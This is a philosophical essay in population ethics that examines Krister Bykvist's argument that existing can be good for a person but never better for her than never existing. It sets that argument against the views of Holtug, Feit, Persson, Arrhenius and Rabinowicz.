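# Krister Bykvist on whether coming into existence can benefit a person

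## The question, and the sense in which creating someone can benefit her

In *The benefits of coming into existence*, Krister Bykvist (2007) argues that creating a person can be good or bad for her, because she may lead a good or a bad life, but that being created can never be better or worse for her than never existing. His reason is that nothing has any value, even neutral value, for someone who does not exist.

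The question belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many people there will be. Most people accept at least a defeasible duty to benefit others and avoid harming them, and utilitarians hold that this duty is the whole of morality. It is easy enough to see how the duty applies to people who exist already, or who will exist whatever anyone does, but much less clear how it applies when a couple decide whether to have a child. Would the child gain by coming into existence, and would she lose if they decided against it? The answers also matter for moral theory, because many philosophers find it evident that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) point out in *The Value of Existence* that what this restriction implies about future people depends on whether existing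 can be better for a person than not existing.

Bykvist starts by comparing late abortion with contraception. Most people think that the two choices differ morally, and not merely because of side effects on the parents or on society. A late abortion directly makes someone worse off, whereas successful contraception does not. But if failing to create someone can harm her, a couple who use contraception also impose a loss on somebody, and the duty of beneficence gives no ground for treating the two decisions differently. The contrast assumes that a late foetus is already an individual whose life can go well or badly. Someone who thinks that a person begins to exist only some time after birth faces a different problem, because that view puts infanticide on a par with contraception.

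### Three positions

Jesper Ryberg, Nils Holtug, Ingmar Persson and R. M. Hare claim that creating people can benefit or harm them in every sense in which we can benefit or harm existing people. Of these four, only Holtug and Hare claim outright that failing to create someone can also harm her.

David Heyd, Bernard Williams, and John Bigelow with Robert Pargetter take the opposite view, that creating people does not benefit or harm them in any plausible sense. A 1967 passage by Jan Narveson, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, shows why this view is attractive. Narveson argues that a birth increases nobody's happiness, since there is no earlier, less happy child to compare with the new one. He later came to hold that creating people can harm them but cannot benefit them.

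The remaining position is that creating a person benefits or harms her in one sense but not in another, while failing to create her does neither in any sense. Derek Parfit defended a version of it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Thomas Nagel and Susan Hurley also hold it. Jeff McMahan holds it too in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013), where he calls the benefits of being caused to exist "existential benefits".

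Bykvist argues for this moderate position indirectly, by attacking the two extremes. He finds it unattractive to say that beneficence has no bearing on creation, because creating a miserable person seems to involve some sort of harm. The moderate position allows for that harm. It is also compatible with the claim that we have stronger reason to benefit existing people than to create happy ones, though Bykvist does not make that claim. He leaves open how to weigh the two kinds of benefit, and whether morality should distinguish between them.

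### Two kinds of benefit and four questions

A person enjoys an absolute benefit when she is in a state that is good for her, whatever the alternative would have been. She enjoys a comparative benefit when she is in a state that is better for her than some alternative. Harms divide in the same way. A lottery winner who can finally lead a rich and fulfilling life enjoys both kinds of benefit. A dying cancer patient whose treatment reduces her suffering without ending it enjoys only a comparative benefit, because her state is still bad. Someone who contracts a horrible cancer suffers both kinds of harm, while a moderately rich person who loses a fair amount of money may suffer only a comparative harm, because she may still be doing well. "Enjoying" a benefit or "suffering" a harm means only that the benefit or harm is hers, whether or not she feels anything. Bykvist accepts, for example, that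 deception can harm a person even if it makes no difference to her experience.

"Good for" also has many uses, but the relevant one here concerns a person's well-being, what makes her life good in itself for her. It does not mean that she judges the thing valuable, or desires it, or has reason to desire it or bring it about. A person can get what she desires without her life going better. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Parfit got what he wanted, but it is not plausible that his own life went better for it. So although many people are glad to be alive, and some wish they had never existed, these attitudes do not settle whether existing is better or worse for them.

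Bykvist now divides the original question into four. For a person, Ann, existence is the state of affairs that Ann exists at some time, and non-existence is the state of affairs that Ann never exists. For each, he asks whether it can be an absolute benefit or harm to her and whether it can be a comparative one.

| | Absolute benefit or harm? | Comparative benefit or harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann exists at some time | Yes, through the life she leads | No: things would not have been worse or better for her had she never existed |
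| Ann never exists | No: nobody could enjoy or suffer it | No, for the same reason |

These questions are about creating someone at all, not about how she is created. How someone is created can make her better or worse off than she would have been if created differently. For example, a woman who takes heavy drugs during intercourse may leave the resulting child worse off than the same child would have been without the drugs. In McMahan's example, someone can cause a person, P, to exist and live for 80 years, cause P to exist and live for 60, or cause nobody to exist. The longer life is better for P than the shorter one, but neither is better for P than never existing. Such cases are fairly rare in practice, since changing the conditions of conception usually results in a different child.

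### What Bykvist takes for granted

All four answers rest on actualism, the thesis that an individual has properties or stands in relations in a possible world (a complete way things might have been) only if it exists in that world. This is stronger than the truism that a property needs something to have it. A possibilist, who believes in merely possible individuals, can accept the truism and add that a merely possible Ann can have the property. Bykvist doubts that this would help, because something that only could have been a person is not one, any more than something that only could have been fat is fat. At best, such a thing could have had well-being.

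Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, reject what actualism implies about people who never exist. They argue that we can talk sensibly about the further children Admiral Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar. On their view, a son who would have had a great life has at least the property of having one in that counterfactual situation, so never existing can be worse for him. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz read this as treating persons as abstract objects, something like collections of properties, and reply that abstract objects have no bodies, cannot be happy or sad and make no decisions. This reply seems right. An actualist can agree that we know a good deal about how things would have gone if Nelson had had another son, but it does not follow that there is now someone for whom things are going worse. The "yes" in the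 table does not depend on this dispute, because Ann exists if her parents create her, and only the negative answers depend on actualism.

Bykvist also takes "good for", "bad for", "neutral for", "better for" and "worse for" at face value, as genuine relations between states of affairs and people, because this explains why certain inferences are valid. If exercise is good for me, then there is someone for whom exercise is good. If everything that is good for me is bad for you, and exercise is good for me, then exercise is bad for you. A relation can hold only if there are things for it to relate. Together with actualism, this means that nothing can be good for Ann in a world where she doesn't exist.

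On Bykvist's account, the things that have value for people are abstract states of affairs, some of which make up whole possible lives. A state of affairs can exist as an abstract object without obtaining (being the case). While Ann is alive, the state of affairs that she never exists does not obtain, but we can still think about it and compare it with others. This assumption helps Bykvist's opponents. If only obtaining states of affairs or concrete events could have value for people, he would win at once, because Ann's non-existence never obtains while there is an Ann for it to have value for. Bykvist (2015) later refined the idea in *Being and Well-Being*, proposing that valuable states of affairs are possible "value-makers" of the world.

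### How existing can be good for someone

Suppose Ann's parents create her and she leads a happy life. That life is intrinsically good for her, meaning good in itself. Creating her is instrumentally good for her in the sense that if they create her, she will lead a life that is intrinsically good for her. If her life would be wretched, creating her is instrumentally bad for her. It is neutral if her life would contain only neutral states or if its good and bad parts would exactly balance.

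Bykvist uses "instrumental" in a wide sense. Some philosophers reserve the word for strict causes, and he concedes that it sounds odd to say that creating Ann causes her to have a happy life. His claim requires only that she would have one if she were created. He also does not need the vitalists' view that existing is good in itself. On the standard view, bare existence is intrinsically neutral, and the value comes entirely from what the life contains.

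Philosophers disagree about how much of a life to attribute to the act that began it. McMahan imagines a doctor who negligently prescribes a risky fertility drug, which leads to the existence of a child with a painful congenital condition. Some philosophers hold the doctor's act responsible for the pain of the condition but not for a toe the child stubs many years later, even though the child would not have existed without the drug. Bykvist's conditional covers the whole life, including the stubbed toe.

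One might grant all this and still deny that creating Ann benefits her, on the ground that it lacks some feature that all other benefits share. Perhaps a benefit needs a recipient who already exists before the act. Bykvist answers with a case from Parfit in which a man leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. The man harmed the child even though the child did not exist when he acted. This example removes only the worry about timing, because the harm is still an ordinary comparative one. If the man had safely buried the glass, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed.

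A more serious objection is that creating Ann does not make her better off than she would otherwise have been. Bykvist agrees, but replies that the same is true of some benefits and harms to existing people. Suppose an agent has to cause someone severe pain and chooses to cause as little as possible. His victim would not have been better off if he had done otherwise, but surely he still harms her, and this is what makes the situation tragic. Or suppose he gives someone an intense pleasure when his only alternative is to give her an even more intense one. He benefits her without making her better off than she would otherwise have been.

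The pain case differs from Ann's because the person in pain exists whatever the agent does, while Ann exists only if the agent creates her. McMahan, who shares Bykvist's conclusion, notes that all ordinary benefits and harms have a comparative dimension that creation usually lacks. The lesser pleasure is worse for its recipient than the greater one would have been, and the lesser pain is better for the victim than the greater one. But Ann's happy life is neither better nor worse for her than never existing. So Bykvist's cases do not show that an act can benefit or harm someone when no comparison is available.

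They may still show enough. In the pain case, inflicting the least pain is better for the victim than anything else the agent could have done, so in the comparative sense he has benefited her. If he still harms her, the harm must come from the badness of the pain, not from the comparison. It is then hard to see why a comparison should have to be available.

Someone who thinks that all harm is comparative could respond by changing the baseline. McMahan considers this move for an amputation that saves the patient's life, which is a harm compared with what would have happened if the dangerous condition had never arisen. Similarly, the pain is a harm compared with a situation in which nobody had to hurt the victim. This is probably the best response available, but it weakens the objection to existential harms. If the baseline can be something that was never among the agent's options, then a person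 with a wretched life will often have one too, namely the better life she would have led without the disease that ruins it. (That is a comparison with another life, of course, and does nothing to show that never existing would have been better for her.)

The pleasure case is less convincing than the pain case, since one could say that the agent has only deprived the recipient of something. A reader who accepts only the pain case will be drawn towards Narveson's mixed position. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, argues that this position cannot be right. If a life can be bad for someone without being worse than an alternative, a life can also be good for someone without being better than an alternative. At most, our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them.

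In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had taken a different and more cautious approach. He was willing to grant that, creation aside, an act benefits a person only if it is better for him than the alternative, which Bykvist denies. But Parfit argued that creation is a special case, and that ruling it out because it lacks a feature all other benefits share begs the question. He added, by analogy, that if someone benefited me by saving my life just after it started, I need not deny that its starting benefited me. He meant to show only that the belief that creating someone can benefit him is defensible.

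Parfit gives a more direct argument in his 2017 essay. If Sam already exists and we fill his life with suffering, we harm him by doing something bad for him. Parfit claims that causing Sam to exist with a life full of suffering is no less bad for him. On its own, this argument is open to the same objection as before. The existing Sam would have had a better life if we had left him alone, so a critic can say that the harm consists in that loss. The argument is stronger when combined with Bykvist's pain case, in which the agent harms the victim even though she loses nothing by what he does. The critic would then have to explain why a harm that involves no loss should still require a victim who would have existed anyway.

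## Whether never existing can have a value for the person

Bykvist argues that never existing is neither good nor bad for Ann, even if existing can be good or bad for her. On his view, a benefit must be something that somebody could enjoy, and a harm must be something that somebody could suffer. If Ann never existed, there would be no Ann to enjoy or suffer her nonexistence.

### A benefit nobody could enjoy

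Since "enjoying" a benefit only means being its recipient, the premise is that a state of affairs can be good for Ann only if it could obtain in a world where Ann exists. It is not enough for the state to exist as an abstract object during her lifetime, since a lottery win that never happens does her no good merely because we can describe it. But the premise does not seem to require that Ann be alive when the benefit arrives. If it is good for her that people read her novels after her death, then she exists at some time and people do read the novels. The premise therefore leaves open whether death and later events can be bad for people.

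Bykvist supports the premise by pointing out that it holds for every kind of benefit. Nobody can gain financially, morally or aesthetically from a state of affairs unless she exists and the state obtains. So it would not help to say that the benefits of non-existence are special and have nothing to do with well-being. He also argues that whatever is good for a person must be capable of adding value to her life, and never existing adds nothing to any life. (He says only "capable", because a good thing can make a whole life worse through its relation to the rest of that life.)

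These considerations are plausible, but the premise is very close to the conclusion. Someone who thinks that never existing would be good for a person because it spares her a wretched life will not grant that a benefit needs a recipient. Nils Holtug, for example, claims that a person's own non-existence can harm her. Bykvist replies that Holtug means only that the person does not exist and that, if she had, existing would have been intrinsically better for her than not existing. A comparative harm, as we ordinarily understand it, involves actually being in a worse state. We cannot truthfully say that Santa Claus suffers a harm from never having been created. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who think that never existing can be worse for someone who never exists, would reject the premise outright. But Holtug accepts actualism, so he cannot easily follow them, and he does seem to be using "harm" in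 a new sense.

### Zero value and no value

Never existing might still be neutral for Ann, which would be a problem for Bykvist's view. If never existing has zero value for her and her happy life has positive value, the life is better for her than never existing. A wretched life would be worse for her than never existing. And since existing is a state Ann can be in, she could enjoy the comparative benefit.

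In *Being and Betterness*, Johansson (2010) thinks that Bykvist pays too much attention to zero value. Someone who believes that existing is extrinsically better for a person, because of the good life that comes with it, will probably say that never existing has negative extrinsic value for her. Johansson holds that existing can be better for a person, but not for Holtug's reasons. So refuting the claim about neutrality does not refute every form of existence comparativism, though it does remove the simplest argument for it.

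Many writers have assigned zero value to non-existence by stipulation. Holtug gave an argument in 2001, which runs as follows:

1. A person's existence or non-existence has zero value for her if and only if no positive or negative values befall her, or those that do cancel out.
2. If a person exists and no positive or negative values befall her, her life therefore has zero value for her.
3. No positive or negative values befall a person who does not exist.
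4. So her non-existence has zero value for her too.

John Broome objected that having no value differs from having zero value. Logic has no temperature, but it does not follow that its temperature is zero and that it is colder than the ocean. Holtug answered that something must have certain properties to have zero temperature, but need only lack certain properties to have zero value.

That answer states the disputed claim without supporting it. Everyone can agree that a thing needs some physical nature to have a temperature. The dispute is about whether a thing also needs some nature, such as a mind, to have a level of well-being. In *Why Nonexistent People Do Not Have Zero Wellbeing but No Wellbeing at All* (2013), Ori Herstein argues that it does. A zero level of something can be compared with other levels of it, he says, but having no level cannot. He argues that "nonexistent people" cannot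 have the properties that determine well-being, so they have no level to compare.

Bykvist sides with Broome, but he thinks the main problem lies elsewhere. Holtug moves from the claim that an existence without positive or negative values is neutral for the person to the claim that her non-existence is neutral for her. But there is a person for whom things can be neutral only if she exists. Holtug's wording obscures this, because "a person who does not exist" sounds like it describes somebody who lacks something. If "neutral for" expresses a relation and actualism is true, nothing can be neutral for Ann in a world without her. So Holtug's argument fails even if well-being differs from temperature in the way he claims.

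Melinda Roberts defends a similar view with the example of Nora, whose life is worse than nothing. Roberts grants that Nora would have no properties if she did not exist, but argues that this empty set of properties adds up to a zero level of well-being, which is better than Nora's actual negative level. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the view seems contradictory because Roberts says that the non-existent Nora has no properties and then ascribes to her the property of having zero well-being. They hold that a zero level, like any other level, requires a bearer. An empty set of numbers sums to zero by convention, but we cannot infer from that convention whose well-being we have added up.

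### Neutral as neither good nor bad

A defender of neutrality could avoid the problem of the missing subject by denying that "neutral for" expresses a relation. Calling something neutral for a person would then mean only that it is neither good nor bad for her. Nothing stands in any relation to Ann in a world without her, so her non-existence is trivially neutral for her there, as is everything else, including her suffering horrendously. Bykvist makes three objections.

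Under the proposal, "exercise is neutral for Ann" does not imply "there is someone for whom exercise is neutral", since exercise would be neutral for Ann even in a world where she doesn't exist. This will not persuade someone who already thinks "neutral for" differs from "good for" and "bad for", but it shows that holding this view requires giving up the inference.

The proposal also has strange consequences for what counts as neutral. The number 6 can be neither good nor bad for anyone, so it would be neutral for everyone. Now suppose that you exist and suffer in a world where I do not exist. Your suffering is bad for you and, on this proposal, neutral for me. Since neutral is better than bad, your suffering is better for me than it is for you. To avoid treating this as a genuine comparison between two people, the defender would have to say that "better for one person than for another" does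 not express a relation either.

The last objection concerns egalitarians who care about gaps in well-being. Every possible person who does not exist would be at zero, so perfect equality would require bringing everyone who does exist down (or up) to zero. Even a population of equally happy people would not be perfectly equal. Bykvist remarks that egalitarianism cannot be so easy to refute.

The defender could reply that only the neutral values of existing people matter morally. Bykvist answers that the defender then cannot use the empty kind of neutrality to show that creating people makes things better for them in a morally relevant sense. This doesn't seem to quite follow, because an egalitarian could care only about gaps between people who exist together and still count a zero for Nora, in the outcome where she never exists, when comparing two outcomes for her. The example of your suffering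 is harder to answer because it concerns what "neutral for" means, not what matters morally.

Holtug has also said, in conversation, that he is describing what makes it true that something has neutral value for a person, not what the words mean. The same objections apply, because if the mere absence of good and bad made it true that something was neutral for me, the number 6 would still be neutral for me, and so would your suffering in a world without me.

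### Feit's zero level without a subject

Feit (2015), in *Comparative Harm, Creation and Death*, defends the zero level more carefully. He accepts actualism, so he agrees that Nora would have had no properties if she had never existed, but he thinks that her well-being would still have been zero.

Feit measures the value of an event for a person by subtracting the well-being she would have had without the event from the well-being she has with it. If Nora's lifetime well-being is minus 50 and would have been zero if she had never existed, then coming into existence has a value of minus 50 for her. Feit also wants to hold that death is bad for people after it happens. On this view, Michael Jackson's death is bad for him now because his well-being is now zero and would have been positive if he had lived.

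His argument starts with Greg, who exists but feels neither pleasure nor pain at some time. Assume hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to well-being. It is not the case that Greg is pleased, and it is not the case that he is in pain. According to Feit, these two propositions entail that Greg's well-being is zero. The corresponding propositions about Nora are also true of a world without her, so they must entail that her well-being there is zero.

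Feit borrows a distinction from Kit Fine to explain how this can be true if Nora never exists. A proposition can be true of a possible world without existing in that world. For example, the proposition that Nora never exists is true of a world without Nora, even if the proposition would not exist there. In the same way, it can be true of that world that Nora's level is zero, although nobody there has the property of being at zero. This avoids the contradiction that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find in Roberts.

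Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being without Being?*, reply that Fine's distinction addresses a worry that few critics have. It shows that a proposition about Nora can be true of a world where that proposition doesn't exist. The usual worry is that a person needs some capacity for mental states to have a level of well-being, which the distinction doesn't address. The proposition that Nora's well-being is zero may still be false of every world without her.

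Carlson and Johansson also deny that Feit has established the entailment, even for Greg. That Greg feels no pleasure, feels no pain *and exists* may entail that his well-being is zero. It does not follow that the absence of pleasure and pain is enough without his existence, which is the point in dispute. Bykvist found much the same gap in Holtug's argument, but Carlson and Johansson do not rely on actualism to point it out.

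Other scales do not help Feit. Michael Jackson now has neither wealth nor debts. If that put him at zero wealth, he would be much poorer than he was when alive, poorer than most Americans, and richer than some. He is also no longer attractive or unattractive, but that does not place him in the middle of the scale. Nora would have no rank in popularity in a world that never contained her, even though a dead person towards whom nobody has any attitude may have zero popularity. Carlson and Johansson admit that well-being could be an exception. But anyone who thinks it is needs a reason, and Feit's argument from Greg does not supply one.

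A shoe also feels neither pleasure nor pain. By the same reasoning, Donald Trump's left shoe has a well-being level of zero, and Trump, if he is doing well, is better off than his shoe. Feit considers this at most a minor drawback. For those who find it unacceptable, he suggests that only things that could have had positive or negative well-being can have zero well-being. But then Jackson has a level of zero and the shoe has no level, although neither has any mental states. Hedonists should find that odd, because they believe a person's current well-being depends entirely on that person's current mental states.

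The view does worse without hedonism. Suppose that well-being depends on a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, and that someone who lacks them all is badly off. If Nora never exists, it is true that she has no friends and no knowledge. Feit's reasoning would then give her a negative level, which is absurd. He could say that a person is badly off only if she is in a state of lacking friends and knowledge, and that one must exist to be in that state. But then a hedonist could equally say that zero well-being requires being in a state without pleasure or pain. (One might doubt that a mere lack of goods makes a life bad. Carlson and Johansson mention a life spent entirely in a coma, which many people think is a bad one.)

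Feit also denies that anyone can be harmed by being prevented from existing, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. Suppose that an event prevents Greg from ever existing, and that he would otherwise have had a happy life. On Feit's view, Greg has zero well-being and would have had more without the event, which is what Feit means by a harm. Feit can insist that only someone who has properties can be harmed, but then he needs to explain why harm requires properties if zero well-being does not. He also has to say that Nora would have been better off if an event had prevented her conception, although that event would not have benefited her. Bykvist avoids this strange combination by refusing to assign zero well-being to someone who never exists.

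### Desires about one's own non-existence

One could drop the claim that never existing is neutral for a person in a world without her, and claim only that it is neutral for people who do exist. An actualist can accept this, since Ann exists and can stand in relations to states of affairs that do not obtain.

A desire theory of well-being might explain how existing can be better for a person than never existing. On this theory, things are good for a person if she has a positive attitude towards them, bad for her if her attitude is negative, and neutral if it is neutral. So if Ann is glad to exist and indifferent to never existing, existing is better for her. Jesper Ryberg appeals directly to preference and holds that one thing is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it.

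Bykvist objects that an unrestricted theory of this kind counts far too much as part of a person's well-being. For example, it would count the recovery of Parfit's stranger as part of Parfit's well-being, though it did not make Parfit's own life go better. A state of affairs must involve the person in some clear sense to contribute to her well-being.

This objection does not settle the matter, because Ann's never existing is in one sense about Ann. A desire theorist could exclude desires about strangers and keep desires about her own non-existence. Bykvist replies that if never existing can be neutral for Ann because she is indifferent to it, it could also be good for her if she wanted it, and he has already argued that it cannot be good for anyone. This reply depends on his premise that benefits must be possible to enjoy, which a committed desire theorist may well reject.

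She could also try to avoid the problem by keeping the link between preference and betterness but denying that anything is ever simply good or bad for people. That would leave her theory of well-being seriously incomplete. It may not even be coherent, because if a person prefers something to a state she is indifferent to, it is better for her than that state, and so presumably good for her.

### Persson's merely possible persons

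Ingmar Persson makes a bolder claim in *Inclusive Ethics* (2017). He says that a person who never exists is a merely possible being, so there is a subject for whom never existing can have a value, and that never existing is worse for this being than a good life. His argument has two premises, which he calls incontestable. The first is that nothing is intrinsically good or bad for a being who has never existed. The second is that it is worse for a being that nothing has value for it, good or bad, than that its life is good on balance.

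Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, point out that these two facts can never both be facts. If nothing is good for a being, then it is not a fact that things are overall good for it, so one fact cannot be worse than the other. It is also unclear what it would mean for one fact about value to be worse for someone than another. And the conclusion does not follow, because never existing is not itself a fact about value. They therefore rebuild the argument:

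1. Never existing is, on the whole, neither good nor bad for a merely possible being.
2. If a state of affairs is, on the whole, neither good nor bad for a being, it is worse for that being than any state that is good for it on the whole.
3. So never existing is worse for a merely possible being than an existence that is, on the whole, good for it.

This version is valid. Persson has said in conversation that he would accept it if the second premise were about what *would be* good, bad or worse for a being. That wording would make clear that states have value for a being only when they obtain.

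The second premise repeats Holtug's mistake. Bykvist and Campbell argue that one thing can be better for a being than another only if both have value for that being, just as one thing can be heavier than another only if both have weight. Something can be neither good nor bad for a person because its value for her is undefined. Plausible examples are that 2 + 2 = 4, that happiness is good for people, and that a stranger is unhappy. A neutral state, by contrast, has a value that ranks between good and bad. Holtug has since given up his definition of zero value because of this objection. Persson could reply that comparisons of value work differently from comparisons of weight, but he gives no argument for this.

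The first premise assumes that there are merely possible beings. Persson thinks that this follows from the obvious truth that some beings may begin to exist in the future. But it is possible that the pope will have two children, and it hardly follows that there are now two beings who could be those children. To get from one claim to the other, Persson would need something like the Barcan formula, a disputed principle of modal logic:

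*If there could be something with a certain feature, then there is something that could have that feature.*

When applied to the feature of beginning to exist in the future, the formula implies that if it is possible that some beings will begin to exist, then there are beings who could begin to exist. If they never do, they are merely possible beings. So the formula would give Persson what he wants, but it is highly contestable, and he has told Bykvist and Campbell that he did not mean to rely on it.

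Even if there are merely possible beings, their connection to people like us needs explaining. Bykvist and Campbell imagine Tommy, a child with a painful condition whose life is utterly miserable. Persson wants to say that it would have been better for Tommy never to exist, because things would then have been neutral for a merely possible being. The question is whether that being is Tommy.

If the merely possible being is Tommy, then Tommy, who has a body and a location, could have existed without either. Bykvist and Campbell find this implausible, because they think that whatever is concrete is essentially concrete. If the merely possible being is not Tommy, then its neutral state does not show how things would have been for Tommy, who would not have been around in any sense. Persson seems to accept that the two are distinct. He compares merely possible beings to abstract properties, which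 concrete beings "actualize". But Tommy is still absent from the world in which he never exists, and it is hard to understand how anything could be neutral for something like a property.

A defender of merely possible persons would do better to say that the being is Tommy. Timothy Williamson holds that everything that exists does so necessarily, so Tommy would still have existed if nobody had conceived him, as something neither concrete nor abstract. Someone who accepts this will deny that Tommy is essentially concrete, but she still has to show that things can go better or worse for such an entity, which Williamson leaves open. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that they can, and suggest that a merely possible person has at most a merely possible level of well-being, or rather a range of such levels.

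Persson tries to fill this gap with an analogy. An anencephalic infant, which lacks the capacity for consciousness, has an existence that is neither good nor bad for it. Persson says this is surely worse for the infant than a conscious and happy life would be. Merely possible beings also lack consciousness, so never existing should be worse for them than a good life.

But the infant, unlike a merely possible being, is a living animal with a body. If things can be neutral for either of them, the infant is the better candidate. Persson could answer that a merely possible being has the capacity to become a conscious animal. Bykvist and Campbell reply, following Johansson, that a capacity requires more than a bare possibility. For example, there is a possible world in which you jump to the moon, but you do not have the capacity to do so.

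Even the claim about the infant is open to doubt. Johansson and Ekendahl (2021), in *Does Abortion Harm the Fetus?*, argue that an aborted fetus has no level of well-being, and one might say the same of an infant that can never be conscious. Bykvist and Campbell raise a different doubt, about identity. Suppose that each of us essentially has the capacity for consciousness. If the infant acquired a working brain, a new individual, Beth, would begin to exist, and a good life would benefit her rather than the infant.

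Persson could say that the infant is a human body, and that the body shares in the good life because it constitutes Beth or has her as a part. This gives us too many beneficiaries. Suppose surgeons move Beth's brain into a healthier body that had developed without one, and her life improves. If bodies can have well-being, the new body also gains, perhaps by a different amount from Beth, yet it seems clear that only Beth gains. Someone who thinks that we are essentially living organisms will reject the account of identity behind this argument and can still believe that consciousness would benefit the infant, but the infant exists, unlike the being in Persson's conclusion.

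## Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing

If never existing has no value for Ann, not even neutral value, then nobody can show that her happy life is better for her than never existing by saying that good is better than neutral. But the comparison may not require each to have a value of its own. Existing may be better for Ann than never existing without any further explanation. Bykvist needs another argument against this possibility, and he builds it on one by John Broome.

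### From Broome's argument to Bykvist's

In a passage from *Ethics out of Economics* (1999) that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, Broome argues that living cannot be better for a person than never having lived. If it were, never living would have been worse for her, but there would have been "no her for it to be worse for". By the same reasoning, never living cannot be better for a person than a wretched life, since there would have been nobody for it to be better for. Parfit relied on this reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* when he said that causing someone to exist can be good for him but not better. According to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, Broome accepts that, as a consequence, a life "worth living" can only mean a life worth continuing.

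Broome infers directly from "living is better for her" that "never living would have been worse for her". Bykvist argues in two steps. First, a comparative benefit is a state that somebody is in, so never existing cannot be one, but existing could be. He therefore adds that a comparative benefit must be a gain and a comparative harm a loss. Ann gains by existing only if things would have been worse for her otherwise.

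Two principles capture this. According to Converse, one state is better for someone than a second exactly when the second is worse for her than the first. According to Accessibility, if one state is better (or worse) for someone than another, it would still be so if it obtained. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that existing is better for Ann than never existing.
2. Then never existing is worse for Ann than existing (by Converse).
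3. So never existing would still be worse for Ann than existing if she never existed (by Accessibility).
4. But nothing has any value for someone who does not exist, so nothing could be worse for Ann then.
5. So existing is not better for Ann than never existing.

Swapping "better" and "worse" in the argument shows that existing is not worse for her than never existing either. Showing that the two are not equally good for her requires extending Accessibility to equal goodness, which seems harmless. The argument is valid, so a comparativist has to reject Converse, Accessibility or the claim in line 4.

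### Rejecting Converse

Jesper Ryberg accepts Accessibility but denies Converse. He can therefore say that creating a happy child makes things better for her, without having to say that not creating her would have made things worse for her.

Bykvist finds rejecting Converse as desperate as denying that if one person is taller than another, the second is shorter than the first. He grants that we tend to say "better" when the higher-ranked thing is good and "worse" when the lower-ranked thing is bad, so it sounds odd to call one of two wonderful holidays worse, though it may still be true. Without Converse, we also lose the principle that neutral things are worse than good things. Even if never existing were neutral for Ann and her life were good for her, we could not conclude that never existing was worse for her than her life.

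Holtug argued similarly in the 1990s that existing can be better for a person although never existing is not worse for her, because a person has no properties in a world where she does not exist. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2010), in *Better to Be Than Not to BE?*, reply that he seems to confuse "is worse for" with "would be worse for". Holtug does not need to reject Converse. He can say that never existing *is* worse for Ann, who exists, but deny that it *would be* worse for her if she never existed. He adopted a position of this kind in 2001, and it is a much better basis for resisting Bykvist's argument.

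### Rejecting Accessibility

Rabinowicz suggested this reply in 2000, in conversation with Arrhenius, Broome, Bykvist and Erik Carlson at a workshop in Leipzig. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and it can hold only if all three exist. While Ann is alive, all three do, since the state in which she never exists can exist without obtaining, so the relation can hold. If she had never existed, the two states would still have existed, but the relation could not have held without her. Line 2 of the argument can therefore be true and line 3 false.

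Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the principle they reject Subjunctive Connection. It states that one outcome is better for a person than another only if the other would be worse for her if it came about. This is roughly Converse and Accessibility combined, because Converse takes us from "better" to "worse" and Accessibility takes us from "is" to "would be". They regard Converse as a conceptual truth, so their quarrel is with Accessibility. They propose a weaker principle in two parts:

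- If a person exists in both outcomes, Subjunctive Connection holds.
- If she exists in only one of them, that outcome can be better for her than the other even though the other would not be worse for her if it obtained.

In 2010, Rabinowicz and Arrhenius admitted that this departs from common usage, but thought the departure justified. They concede less in their 2015 chapter, where they suggest that Subjunctive Connection seems obvious only because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists either way. They also explain why it doesn't sound absurd to say that never existing would have been better for Nora, whose life is worse than nothing. On their reading, the speaker compares the two states for Nora as things are, and implies that she exists. The remark becomes absurd only if the speaker adds "if Nora had not existed".

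This is a good reply to Broome, since "existing is better for Ann" does not logically imply "existing would be better for Ann even if she had never existed". But it shows only that comparativism could be true. A relation does not hold between two things just because both exist. Ann and the number 6 both exist, for example, but the number 6 is not good for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore need a positive reason to think that existing is better for Ann, and they appeal to what a guardian angel who cared only about her would prefer.

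Bykvist claims only that Accessibility holds for the kind of betterness that goes with benefits. He agrees that it fails for "preferred by", since Ann can prefer existing to never existing even though she would have had no preferences if she had never existed. But he has a reason to accept it for benefits. A pay rise, for example, is a gain for Ann because she would have had less money without it. If there is no answer to how things would have gone for her otherwise, it is hard to see what she has gained.

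Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that Bykvist assumes one outcome is better for a person than another only if she has more well-being in it. They deny this. They think more well-being always makes an outcome better for a person, but an outcome can also be better for her when she would have had no well-being at all in the alternative. They accept, however, that Ann is not better *off* than she would have been if she had never existed. So if a comparative benefit has to leave someone better off, they have not shown that existing is one, even if they are entitled to call it "better for" Ann.

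Johansson's version of comparativism, on which a person's mere existence can be extrinsically better for her, also conflicts with Accessibility. If Ann had never existed, nobody would have missed out on her life, so never existing would not have been even extrinsically worse for her.

### Possible value-makers

One might try to defend Accessibility by saying that values, unlike preferences, do not depend on what happens to be the case. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report that Bykvist considers this idea in *Being and Well-Being*, under the name Axiological Invariance. On this view, if something has a certain value for a person, it would have that value whether or not it obtained.

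Invariance would entail Accessibility, but it would also conflict with Bykvist's own position. Ann's happy existence is good for her. By invariance, it would still be good for her if she had never existed and it did not obtain. But then there would be nobody for it to be good for. Invariance would therefore rule out the absolute benefits of existing as well as the comparative ones, and Bykvist rejects it as untenable. This objection does not apply to Accessibility, which concerns only what would be true if the state obtained, because Ann exists whenever her happy existence obtains. But without invariance, Accessibility needs some other support.

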